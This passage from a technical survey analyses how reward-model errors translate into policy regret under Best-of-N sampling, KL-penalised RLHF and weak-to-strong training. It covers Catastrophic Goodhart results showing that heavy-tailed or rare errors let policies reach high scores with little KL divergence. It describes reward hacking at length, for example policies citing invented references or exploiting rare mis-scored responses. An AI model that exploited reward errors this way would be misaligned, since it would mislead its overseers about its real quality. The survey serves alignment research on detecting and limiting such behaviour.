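The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues report it with the best β but fix N at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They found that Best-of-N does about as well when N is chosen well. Answers in these experiments are either right or wrong, so the ratio cap equals C and the theory predicts little difference between the methods. The experiments confirm that a large N can do harm, but they do not test whether the two-thirds rate matters for rewards with many levels.

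### Pairwise error and win rate

Sriraman and Block object to both quantities in this analysis. The scale of the scores affects the squared error but not which response Best-of-N chooses. And if people only ever compare responses, the data may not support any numerical reward at all. They instead measure the reward model by its *pairwise error*, the probability that it and the true reward disagree about which of two base-policy responses is better. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. They measure the resulting policy by its *win rate*, the probability that its response is truly better than one from the base policy, with ties again counting one half.

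The change of distribution is simpler here. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so it makes disagreements at most N times as common. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

win-rate regret ≤ N × pairwise error + excess mass at N,

where the excess mass is the part of the comparison policy's probability that lies above N times the base policy's. If the comparison policy has a ratio cap of 10, N needs to be only slightly above 10, and the bound is about 10 times the pairwise error, with no square root. If the overseer knows only C, the excess mass is at most C/N. The best N is then √(C/pairwise error), and the bound becomes √(C × pairwise error).

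Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound for every method that works by drawing and scoring responses. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this standard, up to a logarithmic factor. They conclude that Huang and colleagues found Best-of-N suboptimal because they measured success by expected reward.

A large N still causes reward hacking. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are the worst but get the highest scores, and the reward model ranks the rest perfectly. The pairwise error is about 2%. Best-of-10 has a win rate of 82%, but Best-of-100 usually draws at least one bad response, and its win rate falls to 37%. With N = 300, the win rate is 5%.

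Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses, keep the highest-scoring share 1/M, and return one of these at random. However large N is, no response becomes much more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. In the example with M = 10, the top tenth contains all the bad responses, but they make up only a tenth of it. The win rate approaches 86% as N grows and doesn't fall again. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual method where a decline at large N isn't a concern. They also prove that the chi-squared method's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than this method's, even with the best β. The chi-squared weights depend on the sizes of the scores, while the win rate depends only on their order.

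These results assume that the opponent in each comparison is the base policy. Public evaluations often use a strong fixed model instead. If that model is up to L times as likely as the base policy to give some responses, the error term grows by a factor of L.

### Why neither error measure implies the other

A reward model that doubles every true reward has no pairwise error, but its squared error equals the average squared reward, which is limited only by the range of the rewards.

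The reverse happens when many responses are nearly tied. In a construction by Sriraman and Block, some responses have a high reward and the rest have rewards so close together that a tiny random error reorders them. For example, suppose half of the responses have a true reward of 1 and the other half have rewards spread between 0 and 0.005. The reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01, but it puts at least 6% of pairs in the wrong order. Shrinking the errors and the spread by the same factor can bring the squared error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the 6%. These mistakes barely reduce the expected reward, because the misordered responses are nearly equally good.

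A small pairwise error does not guarantee a good expected reward, because it measures how often the reward model is wrong but not how bad each mistake is. Suppose the base policy gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws. This response has a true reward of −1,000, while other responses have rewards between 0 and 1, but the reward model ranks it first. The pairwise error is about 0.0002. Best-of-100 returns the harmful response 1% of the time, which lowers its win rate by about one percentage point and its expected reward by about 10. If the harm were ten times as bad, expected reward would fall by about 100, but the pairwise error and the win rate would not change. Sriraman and Block prove that, when rewards are unbounded, any method can have arbitrarily large regret in expected reward even as the pairwise error and the excess mass go to zero.

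Pairwise error and win rate therefore suit an overseer who wants to know how often people will prefer a new system's answers, as long as all bad answers do about the same harm. If some mistakes are much more serious than others, the overseer needs expected reward and a measure such as squared error that gives large errors more weight. In the example, the squared error is about 100, which is a clear warning. But computing it requires numerical rewards, and preference data are least informative about large reward differences. The test sample must also contain the harmful response, and 1,000 draws from the base policy would miss it 90% of the time.

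### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Published benchmarks mostly report a reward model's accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the best response highest. How well accuracy predicts results depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the right response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses (Best-of-16) on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average Best-of-16 results.

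Reward models' benchmark scores predicted performance much less well in reinforcement learning than in best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies, about as good as a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data, which scored 60.3 on those tests. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced much worse policies because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the reward scores and makes no response more than 16 times as likely. PPO has no such cap and also uses the sizes of the scores, which may explain part of the difference.

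Best-of-N results are not always so predictable. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, three benchmarks had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.26 with Best-of-N results and 0.03 to 0.37 with PPO results.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative.

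Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can even have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its measured reward kept rising. The study then used another model to compare the reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The other two benchmarks showed similar gaps. If a reward model prefers the better answer because of its bullet points, a policy can raise its score by adding bullet points to bad answers. This comparison covers only one pair of reward models, which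 also differ in other ways.

#### Errors that slow training and errors that help it

Accuracy also doesn't measure how a reward model affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that if the scores barely vary across a policy's responses, the objective is nearly flat and training makes little progress. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the accuracy unchanged but makes the gradient 100 times smaller.

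Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors speed up training. In reinforcement learning of this kind, how fast a response gains probability depends on its current probability and on how far its score exceeds the policy's average. A mediocre but common response can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent but rare one, and training stalls once the mediocre response dominates. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The time saved grows without limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero.

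They found the same effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for following either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Errors on rare responses matter little at first, because they contribute to the gradient in proportion to the responses' probability. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. Suppose that, in their simplified model, the reward error is 1 and an overseer wants the trained policy to stay within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the policy that the true reward would produce. After one unit of training time, the guarantee ensures this only if the wrongly scored responses had a starting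 probability below about one in a million. After two units, the limit is about one in 24 billion.

Shang and colleagues also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average, since such responses rarely gain probability. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

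## Settings where no square root is paid

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The shortfall that a reward error causes on this penalised objective grows with the square of the error, so a bound on squared error gives a linear bound on the shortfall. Some strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels also have a linear guarantee.

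### Reward optimisation with a KL penalty

The objective is

expected reward − KL(policy‖base policy)/η,

where η is a positive number that the developer chooses. A small η keeps the policy close to the base policy, and a large η lets it pursue reward more freely. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's base probability by e^(η × reward) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

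Call this policy optimal if it uses the true reward. For any other policy, the logarithm of its ratio to the optimal policy is the logarithm of its ratio to the base policy, minus η × reward, plus ln Z. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(policy‖optimal) = KL(policy‖base) − η × expected reward + ln Z.

The objective therefore equals (ln Z − KL(policy‖optimal))/η. It is highest when the KL divergence is zero, so the policy the developer obtains falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(obtained‖optimal)/η. Kang (2026) derives the same identity in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*.

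Suppose the developer optimises a reward model that is wrong by Δ on each response. The obtained policy multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities by e^(ηΔ) and rescales them. If ηΔ is small, each probability ratio differs from 1 by about η times the amount by which Δ differs from its average. KL divergence is about half the average square of such differences, which here is η²/2 times the variance of Δ. Dividing by η gives

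shortfall ≈ η/2 × variance of the reward error.

With η = 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 around the average, the shortfall is about 0.005. A square-root bound would give 0.1.

For example, suppose the base policy gives responses A and B equally often. A's true reward is 0.1 and B's is 0, but the reward model scores B 0.1 higher than A. With η = 1, the optimal policy chooses A 52.5% of the time and the obtained policy chooses it 47.5% of the time, which lowers the expected reward by 0.005. Both policies are equally far from the base policy, so the shortfall in the objective is also 0.005. Without the penalty, the obtained policy would always choose B, and its expected reward would be 0.1 below the optimum.

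The square root disappears because a small reward error moves the policy only a small distance, and the penalised objective falls with the square of that distance near its maximum.

#### Which responses the error has to cover

The formula becomes exact if the variance is taken under a particular policy between the optimal one and the obtained one. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a bound of this kind with η in place of η/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that none of these policies makes a response more than e^η times as likely as the base policy does. An overseer who has measured the error only on the base policy's responses can therefore bound the variance under any of them by multiplying the measured variance by e^η, which is about 2.7 at η = 1 but about 22,000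 at η = 10.

The factor matters for rare errors. In the earlier example of invented references, the reward model gives one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers a score of 1 instead of 0. Suppose all other answers deserve 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. At η = 1, the trained policy cites invented references in 0.016% of its answers, and the shortfall is about 0.00006, close to the formula's 0.00005. At η = 20, it cites them in 69% of its answers. The formula with the base policy's variance gives 0.001, but the actual shortfall is 0.63, and the expected reward alone falls by 0.34.

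### What the linear rate saves in data

If the squared reward error falls as 1/n with n examples, reaching a shortfall of s takes about η/s examples instead of 1/s². For η = 10 and s = 0.001, that is 10,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method needs at least the smaller of η/s and 1/s² examples, up to constants and the size of the reward class. The developer saves examples only when the target shortfall is below 1/η, since only then is η/s smaller than 1/s².

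Zhao and colleagues reach the linear rate by collecting data in two stages. The developer first scores the base policy's responses until the learned reward is within 1/η of the true reward on every response. The policy this reward produces then gives each response at least 1/55 of the probability that any policy relevant to the bound gives it. In the second stage, the developer scores this policy's responses, which measures the reward error on the responses those policies are likely to give. The first stage needs more data if the base policy covers the possible responses poorly, but the amount hardly depends on s, so poor coverage adds to the total data needed instead of multiplying it. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. With preferences in place of scores, the data needed in both stages grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as in the earlier bounds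 for the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer can also keep collecting feedback while the policy improves. Methods for this usually add a bonus to the scores of uncertain responses so that the policy samples them. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that the bonus is unnecessary under a KL penalty. The policy never gives a response less than e^(−η) times its base probability, so it keeps sampling every response the base policy would sample. The total shortfall over T rounds grows as the logarithm of T, compared with the classical rate of √T without a penalty. However, the constant factor in this bound is again exponential in η.

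*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic rate to other penalties, with a constant that depends on the penalty. The constant is 1 for the usual reverse KL, but for forward KL it is the largest ratio of a candidate policy's probability to the base policy's, which can be large. The theorem covers a mixture of chi-squared and KL, but not the pure chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues' algorithm, which can give some responses zero probability.

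#### How weak the penalty can be

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, show where the logarithmic rate ends. A learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed number of options and sees a noisy reward each time. The total shortfall, up to logarithms, is about η × options if η is below √(rounds/options), and about √(options × rounds) if η is above it, which is the same rate as with no penalty. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms in both cases.

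With four options and a million rounds, the change comes at η = 500. At η = 5, the total is about 20, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 2,000 without a penalty. Ji and colleagues simulated this case with values of η from 5 to 500 and with no penalty. Without a penalty, the worst total across many reward settings grew as the square root of the number of rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over the rounds, most of all for small η.

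### The root returns for ordinary reward

The penalised objective penalises a policy for its distance from the base policy, but an overseer who wants good answers may not care about that distance. In the example with responses A and B, a policy that always chooses A has an expected reward of 0.1. The obtained policy's expected reward is 0.0475. This shortfall of 0.0525 is about ten times the policy's shortfall in the penalised objective. Most of it comes from the penalty, since even the policy that is optimal under the penalised objective has an expected reward of only 0.0525.

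To bound policy regret, let K be the KL divergence of the comparison policy from the base policy, and let ε² be a limit on the variance of the reward error under the policies between the optimal and the obtained one. The comparison policy's penalised objective is its reward minus K/η. It can't exceed the optimal policy's, which is at most ηε²/2 above the obtained policy's. The obtained policy's penalised objective is in turn no higher than its reward. Together these give

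policy regret ≤ ηε²/2 + K/η.

Take the earlier comparison policy that gives only the correct solutions to a problem the base policy solves 5% of the time. Its K is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. With ε = 0.1, the two terms are:

| η | Reward error, ηε²/2 | Penalty, K/η | Bound on policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 24.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

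For rewards between 0 and 1, the first row guarantees nothing, although its reward-error term is tiny. The best choice is η = √(2K)/ε, which makes the terms equal and gives

policy regret ≤ √(2Kε²).

The square root returns because a smaller error requires a weaker penalty. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that an algorithm with logarithmic shortfall in the penalised objective may not be optimal for ordinary reward. According to their survey of earlier work, methods with a KL penalty still need about 1/s² examples when researchers measure success by reward alone.

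The smaller constant here (2K is 6, while C is 20) does not by itself make this bound better than √(C × squared error) from the previous section, because the two bounds use different errors. ε² limits the error on responses that optimisation makes more likely, while the earlier bound needs only the error on the base policy's responses. Converting between these errors with the factor e^η would give a bound too loose to be useful at η = 24.5, where the factor is about 40 billion.

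#### Using only the top-ranked response

Some systems return the response that the reward model ranks first instead of sampling from the trained policy. Kang shows that the true reward lost this way can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons n, even though the penalised shortfall shrinks only as 1/n. Only the top of the ranking needs to be right, whereas the penalised objective requires the right probability for every response.

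This result relies on a margin, much as the linear bounds for classification do. Under every reward function in the class, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed amount. The class must also contain the true reward. Kang's argument shows that the constants are positive but not how large they are, so an overseer cannot use it to calculate how many comparisons would be enough.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

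In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a range of tasks without seeing any true labels during fine-tuning.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the strong model's error is lower than its weak supervisor's by at least the disagreement between them. Error is the average squared difference from the true values g, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the weak model's labels w and the strong model's predictions s.

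The proof assumes that the strong model's class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. This holds when a developer trains only a final linear layer to predict a number. The proof also assumes that the class contains g, and that training finds s, the function in the class closest to w.

Now move a fraction t of the way from s to g. The result is a weighted average of two functions in the class, so it is in the class too. Its average squared difference from w is

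average (s − w)² + 2t × average (s − w)(g − s) + t² × average (g − s)².

Since s is the closest function to w, this total can't be below its first term. When t is very small, the last term is negligible, so the average of (s − w)(g − s) can't be negative. Setting t = 1 turns the total into the weak model's error, and dropping the middle term gives

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement.

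The points w, s and g form a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees, so the squared length of the side from w to g is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides.

For example, suppose two equally common kinds of request are each harmful 60% of the time. The weak model estimates 0.9 for one kind and 0.5 for the other, so its mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The strong model's class contains only functions that give both kinds the same estimate. The function in that class closest to the weak labels predicts 0.7, so its disagreement with the weak model is 0.04 and its error is 0.01. The strong model is more accurate than its supervisor because it can't represent part of the supervisor's mistake.

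#### When disagreement is a bad sign

If the true probabilities in the example were 0.9 and 0.5, the weak model would be perfect. The strong model would still predict 0.7 for both kinds and disagree with the weak model by 0.04, but its error would be 0.04 instead of zero. The weak labels and the strong model's predictions are the same in both cases, so an overseer who sees only these cannot tell whether the disagreement makes the strong model better or worse than the weak one.

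Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. When they swapped the two models' roles, so that the better model supplied the labels, the disagreement matched the loss in accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both models much less pretraining data. The larger network then learned worse internal representations than the smaller one, so it was no longer the stronger model in the sense the theorem requires.

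If the class contains a function close to g but not g itself, the guarantee weakens by a square root. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound on the strong model's error rises by at most

2√(disagreement × squared distance from g to the class).

With a disagreement of 0.04 and a squared distance of 0.0001, the added term is 0.004. With a squared distance of 0.01, it is 0.04, which cancels the guaranteed improvement. Charikar and colleagues also account for limited training data, which adds another term proportional to n^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples, this term is 0.1 ignoring constants, more than twice the disagreement.

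If we assume nothing about the strong model, its disagreement with the weak model limits only how far apart their errors can be. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) proves a limit proportional to the square root of the disagreement for a broad family of losses. For squared error, if the weak model's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the strong model's error can be anywhere between 0.013 and 0.27.

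#### Experiments with squared error

In Charikar and colleagues' main simulations, a strong network with eight layers learned 100 tasks from the labels of a weak network with two. The strong network's improvement over the weak one almost exactly equaled the disagreement between them, including when the strong network could not represent the target perfectly.

The experiments also covered models that predict properties of molecules, such as solubility. The results for one property, lipophilicity, include eight weak supervisors of different sizes. The supervisor with the lowest value of weak error minus disagreement also produced the best strong model, so this value was useful for choosing between supervisors. But the strong model's error exceeded it for all eight, by 0.04 to 0.17. The simple bound therefore failed on this dataset, and an overseer would have needed the extra terms for limited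 data and an imperfect model class.

### Extending the result to log loss

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences. Each of these comes from a convex function and measures how far the function at one point lies above its tangent line from another point. Squared error and KL divergence are both examples, and the inequality for the triangle holds for all of them. For log loss, the result is

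strong model's log loss ≤ weak model's log loss − KL(strong‖weak).

The class must again be convex and contain the true probabilities. Training must minimise KL(strong‖weak), whereas ordinary log loss on the weak model's labels minimises KL(weak‖strong).

Most classifiers do not form a convex class. For example, the average of two logistic models is generally not a logistic model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k output layers on top of the strong model. This adds an error proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of categories the classifier chooses between. With k = 100, the value they mostly used, the square root is 0.14 for two categories and 3.2 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

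Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to supervise three larger models of the same family on four text datasets. Every strong model had a lower log loss than GPT-2, and larger models disagreed with GPT-2 more and did better. The disagreement was consistently larger than the improvement, contrary to the simple inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of this to the assumption that the class contains the target, since even strong models trained on true labels kept a sizeable loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which the class does contain, the improvement followed the disagreement more closely.

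#### Removing the assumptions about the class

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version that requires neither convexity nor a class that contains the truth. It holds on average over repeated training of both models, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular strong model improves. It also adds a remainder, which for squared error is twice the product of the strong model's root-mean-square error and its root-mean-square distance from the average of all the weak models that could have led to it.

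The remainder is zero if the strong model matches this average, because the weak models' random mistakes then cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that a very large strong model approaches the average in one simple regression problem. Developers can't compute the average directly, but they can approximate it by combining several weak models. In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models on product reviews, combined labels gave a lower test loss than labels from a single weak model.

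The remainder is hard for an overseer to bound. If the strong model's error is 0.06 and the disagreement is 0.04, the remainder cancels the improvement once the distance from the average reaches 0.08. To check this, the overseer would need to know the strong model's true error, which the bound is supposed to limit, and an average over weak models that nobody has trained.

### From lower squared error to better decisions

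Suppose a weak harm classifier has a squared error of 0.10, measured against the true probabilities, and a strong model trained on its estimates disagrees with it by 0.04. If the assumptions of the squared-error theorem hold, the strong model's error is at most 0.06. The overseer can measure the disagreement without true labels, but needs evidence about the weak model's error to turn an improvement of at least 0.04 into a limit of 0.06 on the strong model's error.

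If the system blocks or allows requests, the overseer then has to convert the bound on squared error into a bound on wrong decisions, which brings back the square root. The bound on excess classification error is 2√0.10 ≈ 0.63 for the weak model and 2√0.06 ≈ 0.49 for the strong one, so it falls by only 23% even though the squared error falls by at least 40%. The strong model's bound is still almost useless, because deciding by coin toss never gives an excess above 0.5. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a squared error of 0.0025, and therefore a disagreement of 0.0975 with a weak model whose error is 0.10.

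If every request were certain to be either harmful or harmless, the linear margin bound would apply and would fall from 0.40 to 0.24, preserving the full 40% improvement. For log loss, Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem does not guarantee anything about accuracy, although on three of their four text datasets, accuracy did not fall as the strong models got larger.

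## Heavy-tailed reward error under a KL limit

An overseer often cannot measure the reward error on the responses that optimisation makes more likely. Many developers therefore limit KL(policy‖base policy), with a fixed budget or a penalty, hoping that a policy close to the base policy cannot exploit the errors much. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a KL penalty as the most common way to keep a policy where its reward model is accurate. How well a KL limit works depends on how quickly errors become rarer under the base policy as their size increases.

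### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Let f be any number that depends on the response, such as the reward error, and let K be the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The previous section showed that KL(policy‖optimal) equals K − η × expected reward + ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(η × reward) under the base policy. The same derivation works with f in place of the reward and any positive number t in place of η. Since KL divergence is never negative,

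average of f under the policy ≤ (K + ln Z)/t,

where Z is now the average of e^(tf) under the base policy. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

Now measure f from its average under the base policy, so that the left side is the rise in the average. The tails of f are Gaussian-like with scale σ if Z is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The rise is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives

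rise in the average ≤ σ√(2K).

For σ = 1 and a KL limit of K = 2 nats, the average can rise by at most 2. A normal distribution reaches this bound, because shifting it by two standard deviations gives a KL divergence of exactly 2 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the bound to rewards and adds a term cK for tails that shrink only exponentially, where c is the scale of the exponential. With c = 1, the bound in the example rises from 2 to 4.

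### Why heavier tails remove the limit

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Z is then infinite for every such t, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives no limit, and a counterexample shows that none exists.

Suppose the error under the base policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The average error is then 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. A new policy raises the total probability of responses whose error exceeds some threshold and scales down the probability of the rest. Each row of the table uses a KL budget of 0.1 nats.

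| Threshold | Probability of a larger error, base policy | Probability of a larger error, new policy | Rise in the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.29% | 4,300 |

The rise has no limit as the threshold grows. For a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, it could never exceed 0.39.

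Raising an event's probability from p to a takes about a × ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence. In this example, ln(1/p) is 3 ln x, so under a fixed KL limit a shrinks only as 1/ln x, and the event's contribution to the expected error, a × x, grows without bound. For a normal distribution, ln(1/p) grows as x², so a must shrink as 1/x² and the contribution goes to zero. Exponential tails are the borderline case, where a shrinks as 1/x and the contribution stays roughly constant.

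The KL divergence can even go to zero while the average error stays high. A policy that assigns a total probability of one in 100,000 to errors above a million raises the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, some policy reaches the target within the KL budget, however high the target and however small the budget. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response, and suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses.

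Kwa and colleagues treat the reward model's score as true utility plus error. If the utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same expected utility as the base policy, however high its score. The theorem proves that policies with very high scores and almost no KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They expect worse results when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because a policy with a very high score gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers.

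If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected utility without limit. The penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × utility) × e^(η × error). Because error and utility are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of utility, so that distribution is the same as if the developer had optimised utility directly.

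#### When error depends on utility

Without independence, light tails are not enough. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, utility has a standard normal distribution. Responses with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The error therefore averages zero at every level of utility. But very high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because large errors are more common than equally large utilities. As the developer selects more strictly for score, the average utility approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even within the middle group, selection favours utilities close to 1.)

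Utility can also fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when utility and error are jointly normal, expected utility rises with the score as long as utility varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the paper's formula allows a decline. For example, with a utility variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected utility by 0.25. The Donsker–Varadhan bound also applies to minus the utility, so under a KL limit of K, expected utility can fall by at most σ√(2K), where σ is now the scale of the utility's tails.

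Heavy tails make selection riskier even if the error is independent of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. By the paper's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal is enough to select the top 14% of options, but no smaller share. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The paper also constructs a case in which the error's tail is thicker for worse outcomes, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. In that case the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, so an overseer who checked only these would miss the problem.

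### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator, which estimates how quickly a distribution's tail shrinks from its largest values. Pythia's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

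They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama's probability of producing it was only e^(−1,340). Raising that probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the average score by about 0.02. If the scores were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

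More recent measurements also point to light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of Skywork-Reward-V2's scores closely matched that of a normal distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Mixtures of normal distributions fitted to these scores predicted how Best-of-N accuracy changed with N, including where it began to fall.

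However, tail shape is easy to misestimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of language models' responses. Adding noise to one model seemed to raise its tail index (higher means a heavier tail) by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 also looked heavy-tailed, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2, because the upper limit distorted the fit. After a transformation removed the limit, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across different tail cut-offs.

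These studies mostly measure the tail of the score, while the theorem concerns the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the score. But this argument covers only errors that raise the score. If the reward model gives a disastrous response an ordinary score, the error is enormous but can't be detected from the distribution of scores.

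### If the reward is bounded

A language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward has a largest value and, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If errors lie between 0 and B, the average error cannot exceed B, and by Pinsker's inequality it rises by at most B√(K/2) under a KL budget of K nats. At 2 nats this limit equals B, so the KL budget adds no information.

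Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one in 10 million of the base policy's responses, where its error is 1,000. Under a KL limit of 2 nats, a policy can give these responses a probability of 15%, which raises the average error to 150. A sample of 30,000 responses from the base policy would have a 99.7% chance of containing none of them. To keep the average error below 1, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 0.008 nats.

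Most reward models have no built-in limit on their scores, as Mroueh points out, but a developer can clip the scores to limit how much a policy can gain from any one response. Clipping doesn't limit the error if the true harm can be much larger than the range of the scores. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one if its reward is clipped.

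A chi-squared limit, like the one behind the regularisation described earlier, works much better in these examples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error rises by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the one-in-10-million example, the standard deviation is 0.32, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows a rise of at most 0.32. In the earlier table, the policy with a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 46,000. The overseer still needs to know the standard deviation, and a sample that misses the large errors would underestimate it.

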